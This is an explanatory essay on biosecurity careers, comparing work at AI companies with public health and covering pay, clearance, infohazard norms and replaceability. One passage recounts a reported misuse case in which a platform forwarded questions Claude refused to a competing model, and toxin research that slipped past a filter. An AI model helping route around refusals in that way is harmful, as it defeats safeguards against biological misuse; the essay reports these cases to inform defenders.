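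These numbers are evidence that employers don't advertise only for experienced people, but they don't show who got the jobs. A post open to junior applicants may also be open to senior ones, who will often win in a competitive field. The essay's author replied that many of the apparent openings were part-time projects or invitations to express interest, and that others required a master's degree or PhD. The author estimated that a young person without a PhD would be competitive for at most five to ten of the entry-level positions on the board at the time.

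The counts also cover all of biosecurity, and 80,000 Hours chooses which jobs to post. Pivotal's *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* cites an estimate that about 160 people work full-time on the most extreme biological risks. A field that small is unlikely to have produced 287 vacancies in a year, so many of the postings were probably for broader biosecurity work. The number that involved AI is unknown.

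Others think beginners underrate their chances. sharmaayushmaan (2026), who works with student groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism, argues in *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* that the field can absorb people of any background who start projects without waiting for permission. The piece suggests that students set up campus groups, organise events and persuade experienced professionals to switch to the field, but it concedes that the community tends to be geared towards people in mid-career or later.

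One reader wrote that he had not planned to work in biosecurity, but answered a post by Tessa Alexanian with a basic demonstration of software for checking customers who order DNA. The demonstration grew into a year-long project, and senior people gave him advice because so few others were working on the problem.

The essay seems more accurate about salaried specialist posts. A 22-year-old can't do the UK AISI virologist's job, and Horizon places its junior fellows only in think tanks. But jobs that need software skills are more open. SecureBio, which says it has hired mostly senior people, advertised a bioinformatics engineering job that required two years' experience but no postgraduate degree. A student who can program could plausibly get in within a few years of graduating, while one who wants to judge pathogen research will probably need a doctorate.

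### Clearance, citizenship and work tests

Residency requirements for security clearance can rule out even the best candidate for a job. UK AISI's virologist must obtain Security Check clearance, for which people should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years, and then Developed Vetting, which typically requires about ten years. The institute sponsors the process, so applicants don't need clearance in advance. It may consider applicants of any nationality, but a foreign postdoctoral researcher who arrived three years ago would probably not meet the residency requirement.

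American programmes differ in how open they are to non-citizens. Horizon admitted green-card holders to its 2026 cohort but offered no visa sponsorship, and non-citizens might be ineligible for placements requiring clearance, according to terms reposted by Opportunity Desk (2025). The National Academies' *NASEM Biotechnology Regulatory Fellowship Program* is stricter and requires US citizenship, an advanced degree and three to five years' experience. 80,000 Hours advises people to look for security-related jobs in their own country, because governments may trust foreigners less. ERA and MATS help with visas, so they suit people who want experience abroad.

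Selection usually includes a sample of the work. UK AISI asks for a CV and short answers, holds a screening interview, and then sets a take-home exercise that applicants discuss with a specialist. Two more interviews follow. Horizon pays applicants for a short work test. MATS sets a 20-minute reasoning test covering numbers, probability and spatial problems, and its mentors may add their own tests. MATS says it routinely accepts people who have applied several times. ELBI asks for a 1,000-word essay on a current biosecurity issue and rejects applicants who have AI write most of it. Writing a few short, clear judgements on public evidence is good practice for nearly all of these.

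### Showing ability when you can't publish everything

Newcomers to most research fields prove themselves by publishing, but in biosecurity a clever article about a weakness could help someone exploit that weakness, and an employer may see the article as a sign of poor judgement.

*Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024) sets out norms for people on BlueDot's course. It advises against brainstorming new ways to cause harm, and suggests using well-known historical examples and concentrating on defences that work against many threats. It also tells newcomers to consult others before publishing, because even if 24 people have independently noticed something dangerous and kept quiet, the 25th can still release it, and that can't be undone. The risk also depends on the level of detail. It is generally safe to say that some DNA suppliers don't screen their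 orders, but a list of those suppliers would be hazardous.

These norms have a drawback for beginners. According to *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, even senior people disagree about what is hazardous, and they can't always explain an objection without spreading the information. Junior people then defer to them without learning the reasons. The post also notes that the guidance, written for reading groups, doesn't cover blogs, shared documents or conversations with chatbots. Alexanian replied that some colleagues she respects find the guidance too cautious, while others would prefer stricter and more explicit rules.

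Plenty of useful work is safe to share publicly. An engineer can publish a tool for verifying customers, a statistician can criticise the design of an uplift study, and a policy specialist can explain what a university must do to comply with NSTM-6. For more sensitive work, a supervised project is better than a solo blog post. MATS has mentors agree publication rules with fellows early on, and its stream on DNA synthesis screening requires a confidentiality agreement and a review before publication. Fellows should ask at the start what they will be able to show afterwards. If that is very little, they can ask whether the mentor will describe the quality of their work to a future employer.

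## Should a biosecurity specialist join an AI company or stay in public health?

AI companies hire biosecurity specialists to test models before release, decide what a model may answer, investigate misuse and deal with governments. Many of the people who qualify already work in public health or national security, so hiring them can take expertise away from public institutions.

### The company jobs and their pay

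The senior testing posts require long experience. Google DeepMind's *Principal Virologist, Responsible Development and Innovation, DeepMind*, published in July 2026, requires a virology PhD or equivalent experience, plus 15 years' work with dangerous pathogens in national security, defence or biosecurity. The virologist would run biology evaluations, help design safeguards that don't hold up legitimate science, and brief executives. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* requires at least eight years' technical experience of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The specialist would plan tests in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model, and manage a bounty programme for outside researchers who find weaknesses. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks* is closer to an engineering job and requires machine-learning research skills that few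 virologists have.

OpenAI has also advertised for someone to write the rules for how its models handle chemistry and biology questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Anthropic's enforcement analysts apply similar rules to users' conversations. According to Anthropic, the analyst for biological harms reads these conversations and quickly decides whether they are benign research or a credible attempt at harm.

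Anthropic's *National Security Policy Lead, Biotech* (2026) describes an advocacy job. The person hired speaks for the company on biology to Congress, federal agencies and allied governments. The duties range from partnerships on DNA synthesis screening to strategies for making American biotechnology more competitive. Applicants must hold a top-secret US clearance or have held one in the past two years, so most will come from government or its contractors.

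| Employer and post | Advertised annual pay | Date of advert |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, enforcement analyst for biological harms | $245,000–$285,000 | 2026 |
| Anthropic, biological safety research scientist | $300,000–$320,000 | April 2026 |
| Anthropic, biotech policy lead | $295,000–$345,000 | July 2026 |
| OpenAI, biosafety red-teaming specialist | $158,400–$320,000, plus equity | Undated |
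| OpenAI, biological and chemical risk researcher | $310,000–$460,000, plus equity | Undated, now closed |
| Google DeepMind, principal virologist | $307,000–$427,000, plus equity and a 30% target bonus | July 2026 |
| RAND, biosecurity research resident | $141,800–$267,100 | Undated |
| UK AISI, virologist | £65,000–£145,000, plus pension | Closed September 2026 |

Axios' *Help wanted* gives a slightly lower range, $295,000–$445,000, for what appears to be the same OpenAI researcher job. UK AISI's normal maximum pay for its virologist is below the minimum for an Anthropic enforcement analyst at any recent exchange rate. UK AISI also contributes nearly 29% of base salary to a pension, but base salary is only about half of total pay at the top grade. The standard US federal pay scale, which covers many jobs at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), stops a little short of $200,000,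 though special rules let agencies pay some doctors and scientists more.

Some of the pay gap reflects seniority, since few people have the 15 years of experience Google DeepMind asks for. RAND's salary range also overlaps with OpenAI's for the red-teaming post, so leaving a company for a think tank doesn't have to mean a large pay cut.

### What a company can offer

Staff at AI companies see evidence that outsiders can't. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an investigation that began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have enhanced a virus. The research could have helped vaccine developers, but it was due to take place at a military institute, so staff looked further. They traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic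 doesn't offer it. The platform's developer had programmed it to send questions Claude refused to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts and told other AI companies and government authorities, but the operator was back within days.

A public-health agency would have struggled to discover any of this. The same evidence can also change how a company designs its safeguards. In two other cases, researchers worked on toxins largely unhindered because Anthropic had designed the filter to keep novices away from known weapons. Both projects had mainly medical stated aims, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm. But it concluded that a filter can't reliably detect intent in work this technical, and that it should offer its most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users.

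Findings about biological risk have also affected model releases. Anthropic added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because the model's evaluation results had improved. It later judged that Opus 4 had been well below the level at which it could help a sophisticated user. It restricted biology further in Fable 5 because it could no longer say the same of newer models. SecureBio's warning about screening evasion led OpenAI to revise GPT-6.2 Astra in under three weeks. The US government, by comparison, was 15 months late with its new screening policy.

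In all three cases, however, the company strengthened its safeguards and released the model anyway. These cases are evidence that specialists can change how a company releases a model, but not that they can stop a release. SecureBio also got its result from outside the company.

### What a specialist gives up

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially updated in August 2024) says that some safety jobs at these companies are probably among the most valuable anywhere, but advises against most other jobs there unless the applicant greatly trusts the leadership. Its main reason is that most staff, including those in sales and marketing, speed up the development of systems that nobody yet knows how to make safe. The article discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, which creates a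 conflict of interest.

Most biosecurity posts are on the favoured side of that distinction, some more clearly than others. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful systems from theft does good however responsible the company is, while the value of communications work depends on the company. By the same reasoning, an enforcement analyst who stops a dangerous user does some good even at a reckless company. The value of the biotech policy lead depends much more on whether Anthropic is asking governments for the right things.

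Money can also distort a specialist's judgement. Staff with equity gain when the company's value rises, and 80,000 Hours warns that "golden handcuffs" keep some people in jobs they think they should leave. It recommends saving enough to be able to resign and maintaining friendships with people whose income doesn't depend on the company. It also advises watching for changes in duties, because some companies have encouraged applicants for safety posts to try other roles.

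Employees of AI companies have less control over what they publish. Anthropic chose to disclose five misuse cases, but an analyst who thought a sixth should be public would need the company's permission. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and stopped only after a public outcry. Government work on dangerous biology is often secret too, so the main difference is who decides what to publish and what the decision-maker stands to lose.

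Company commitments are a weak basis for a career plan because a company can withdraw them. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, joined Nobel laureates, legal scholars and technology executives in signing *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

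Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the statement, but it had already answered a similar charge in September. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher for three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, had resigned and said that both companies cared more about beating rivals than about safety. Anthropic responded that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its biology testing, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

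Both sides could be right, because a company can have good biological safeguards and still be racing towards something more dangerous. The statement is about self-improving AI and concentrated power, so it is weak evidence about the quality of Anthropic's biosecurity work. The statement matters more to a specialist who worries about lending the company credibility. That concern is serious for a famous virologist whose name reassures regulators, but probably negligible for a junior analyst.

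### What public health can do that a company can't

An AI company can close an account, but it can't inspect a laboratory, trace contacts or stockpile vaccines for a country. 80,000 Hours notes that national governments have a near-monopoly on some measures, including regulation, intelligence and diplomacy.

Surveillance can also prevent an expensive mistake. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) describes a night in 2023 when H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. If the virus was spreading between people, the United States would have to commit billions of dollars within days. Panjabi's team had agreed beforehand that sustained human-to-human spread would trigger action. Working with health officials, they compared data from nearby emergency rooms with earlier years, which was possible only because others had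 been collecting the data for years. They found nothing unusual and decided not to alert the president.

Many public-health defences work whatever the source of an outbreak. A good respirator protects its wearer from a natural virus, a laboratory leak or a weapon, and routine genetic sequencing of sewage could detect any of them. Chatbot safeguards are useless against natural outbreaks and laboratory leaks, and against an attacker who uses a different model. AI companies are starting to do some of this broader work, as Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) illustrates, but they depend on health services to put it into practice.

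80,000 Hours says that people can do valuable biosecurity work without working on AI, but it ranks biological risk as less pressing than AI risk. It thinks a pandemic is less likely to end humanity's prospects and expects AI to do more to shape the long-term future. This ranking is a poor reason to prefer the company job, because a specialist who screens biology questions at Anthropic would work mainly on biological risk, as they would at the CDC. The ranking matters more to someone willing to leave biosecurity for another area of AI safety.

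### Are AI companies draining public health?

Axios concludes that "talent is flocking to the private sector instead of government", but gives no figures. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s job ads read like a threat assessment* reports that fewer than one in a hundred people with AI doctorates go into government. That figure covers AI researchers, who have never been a large part of the public-health workforce.

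Public health has lost staff. The CDC has about 30% fewer employees than before the 2025 cuts, according to a union-backed analysis in CBS News' *CDC staffing drops 30% as layoffs, retirements and resignations reshape agency*. ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026) reported in October that the agency was still slower to rehire than its counterparts, again according to the union. Associated Press' *CDC Has Zombie Programs* (2026) found that Congress still funds some programmes, such as those on Alzheimer's disease and drowning, that have too few staff left to do the work.

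CIDRAP's *95% of CDC workers say Americans will die because of federal cuts* describes a survey in which 99% of respondents said that staff reductions and a lack of leadership had left the agency unprepared for a pandemic or other emergency. Such a survey measures morale better than readiness, but morale affects who stays. Heckman (2026) reports in *CDC looks to bolster employee morale after U.S. loses measles elimination status* that by November 2026 the CDC's director was trying to console staff over the country's loss of its measles-free status.

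These losses do not confirm Axios's claim. Many were layoffs and retirements. The CDC's 30% loss amounts to thousands of people, while Anthropic had 32 safety openings when Axios counted, covering explosives, fraud and cybercrime as well as biology. AI companies could have hired only a tiny share of those who left, although losing a few senior virologists would seriously hurt a small field. Government actions are the main reason people have left public health, and the number who left for AI companies is unknown.

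Other public health agencies may also not share the CDC's troubles. Anyone considering the UK Health Security Agency or ASPR, the American office for health emergencies, should ask the agency directly about its budget and vacancies.

### Where would one person make the most difference?

Specialists have the most influence when they work close to the people who make the binding decisions. AI companies still decide what their models may answer and usually when to release them. Panjabi notes that the accord President Trump and AI executives signed in October 2026 is voluntary and leaves companies largely responsible for defining their own safeguards. A specialist who wants to change a model's behaviour therefore has a good reason to join a company, while one who wants every DNA supplier to screen its orders, or every hospital to have respirators, should work on public policy. Applicants to a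 company can ask who has the power to delay a model's release over biological risks, and whether that person has ever used it.

A specialist also needs to consider replaceability, which is how well someone else would have done the job. 80,000 Hours is sceptical of the argument that company jobs don't matter because somebody would fill them anyway. An offer is evidence that the company thinks the applicant is better than the runner-up, and high salaries suggest that it has trouble finding good people. But 80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model for people to rely on it much. A rough calculation is still useful for working out which facts matter.

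Suppose a virologist at a public-health agency has an offer from an AI company. The numbers in this example are invented, and a point is the same amount of risk reduction in either job. She would achieve 100 points a year at the company, where the next-best hire would achieve 85. At the agency she achieves 60, and her replacement would achieve 50. If she moves, the company gains 15 points a year and the agency loses 10, so she should move. The table shows how the result changes if one or two of the assumptions change.

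| Invented situation | Gain at the company | Loss at the agency | Net effect of moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency finds a good replacement | 100 − 85 = 15 | 60 − 50 = 10 | +5 |
| The company's runner-up is nearly as good | 100 − 95 = 5 | 60 − 50 = 10 | −5 |
| A hiring freeze leaves her old post empty | 100 − 85 = 15 | 60 − 0 = 60 | −45 |
| The post stays empty, but she could achieve little there anyway | 100 − 85 = 15 | 10 − 0 = 10 | +5 |

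The choice depends most on whether the agency would fill the specialist's post if she left, which her manager can probably tell her. An agency as short of staff as the CDC may not fill it, which favours staying. But the cuts can also favour leaving, because an expert without colleagues or a working programme may achieve very little.

The calculation leaves out some effects. If the company's second choice works at another health agency, the virologist keeps that person in public health by taking the job. If her name helps the company win trust it doesn't deserve, she should subtract points from the job's score, and 6 would be enough to reverse the first result.

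Returning to public health from an AI company may be harder than leaving. Employers that value independence, such as governments and outside testers, may worry about a former company employee who still holds shares. Agencies may not be hiring, and a US clearance lapses if nobody sponsors it. But people do return. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* mentions that Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI, is now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute. Waiting to join a company is also less risky than it looks for someone early in their career, because Google DeepMind and Anthropic recruit their most senior biosecurity staff for the experience that public service provides.

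### Jobs in between

Government institutes offer much of what makes a company attractive. UK AISI promises access to several companies' models before release, opportunities to publish and freedom from "product pressure". Its staff can compare companies, which an employee of one can't easily do. They advise on releases, but the companies can ignore their advice. A strong applicant may be more valuable at the institute because it pays less and can't outbid a company for somebody equally good.

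RAND has advertised a biosecurity research residency that lasts two years, can be renewed for a third, and could lead to a longer job. The resident leads a team of more than five people with over $10 million in funding. RAND says its former staff have gone to Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Congress and UK AISI, so the post keeps both routes open. For a specialist who is unsure about companies, it looks like a better first move than a job with equity that pays more the longer they stay.

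A secondment is safer still if the home employer guarantees the old job in writing. UK AISI takes some staff on secondment. The guarantee doesn't necessarily protect the agency, which needs someone to cover the work in the meantime. In the invented example, if the secondment happened during a hiring freeze, the agency would lose the same 60 points a year until the virologist came back.

Outside testing lets a specialist influence a model without joining the company. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra in this way. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment partly because it works with a range of external testers. A public-health scientist might contribute to such a project, or to OpenAI's bounty programme, while keeping their job, if their employer's conflict-of-interest rules allow it. But the company decides who gets access and for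 how long, and a tester who depends on its contracts may hesitate to embarrass it. Panjabi wants pre-deployment testing by independent evaluators instead of reliance on voluntary company disclosures. If governments made such testing compulsory, testers would no longer need the company's goodwill to get access to a model.
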